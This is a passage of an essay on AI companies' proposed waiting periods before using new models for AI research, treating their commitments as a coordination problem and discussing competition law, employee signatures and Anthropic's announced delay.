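The companies have also not said what they would do at each level of compliance by their rivals. An agency could ask each company, as experimenters ask players in a public goods game, how long it would keep a new model out of research if none of its rivals waited 60 days, if one did, and if all did. A company that would wait 60 days only if the others did is in something like an assurance game, while one that would wait only 14 days even then needs a law to make it wait longer. The agency could turn the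 answers into binding commitments. The companies may be unable to make such an agreement among themselves, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The lack of a conditional contract is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, though refusing to sign one after Congress had granted an exemption would be much better evidence.

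Nobody has published the views of employees who did not sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of any company's staff agrees. A bill with a real chance of passing would reveal which companies lobby for a rule that might bind them, and whether they privately try to weaken the waiting period.

Anthropic's conduct will provide some evidence sooner. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Starting on schedule would show little. Extending the delay while Google and OpenAI release new models would set Anthropic back much more than the first six weeks did, and would be hard to explain by concern for reputation alone.
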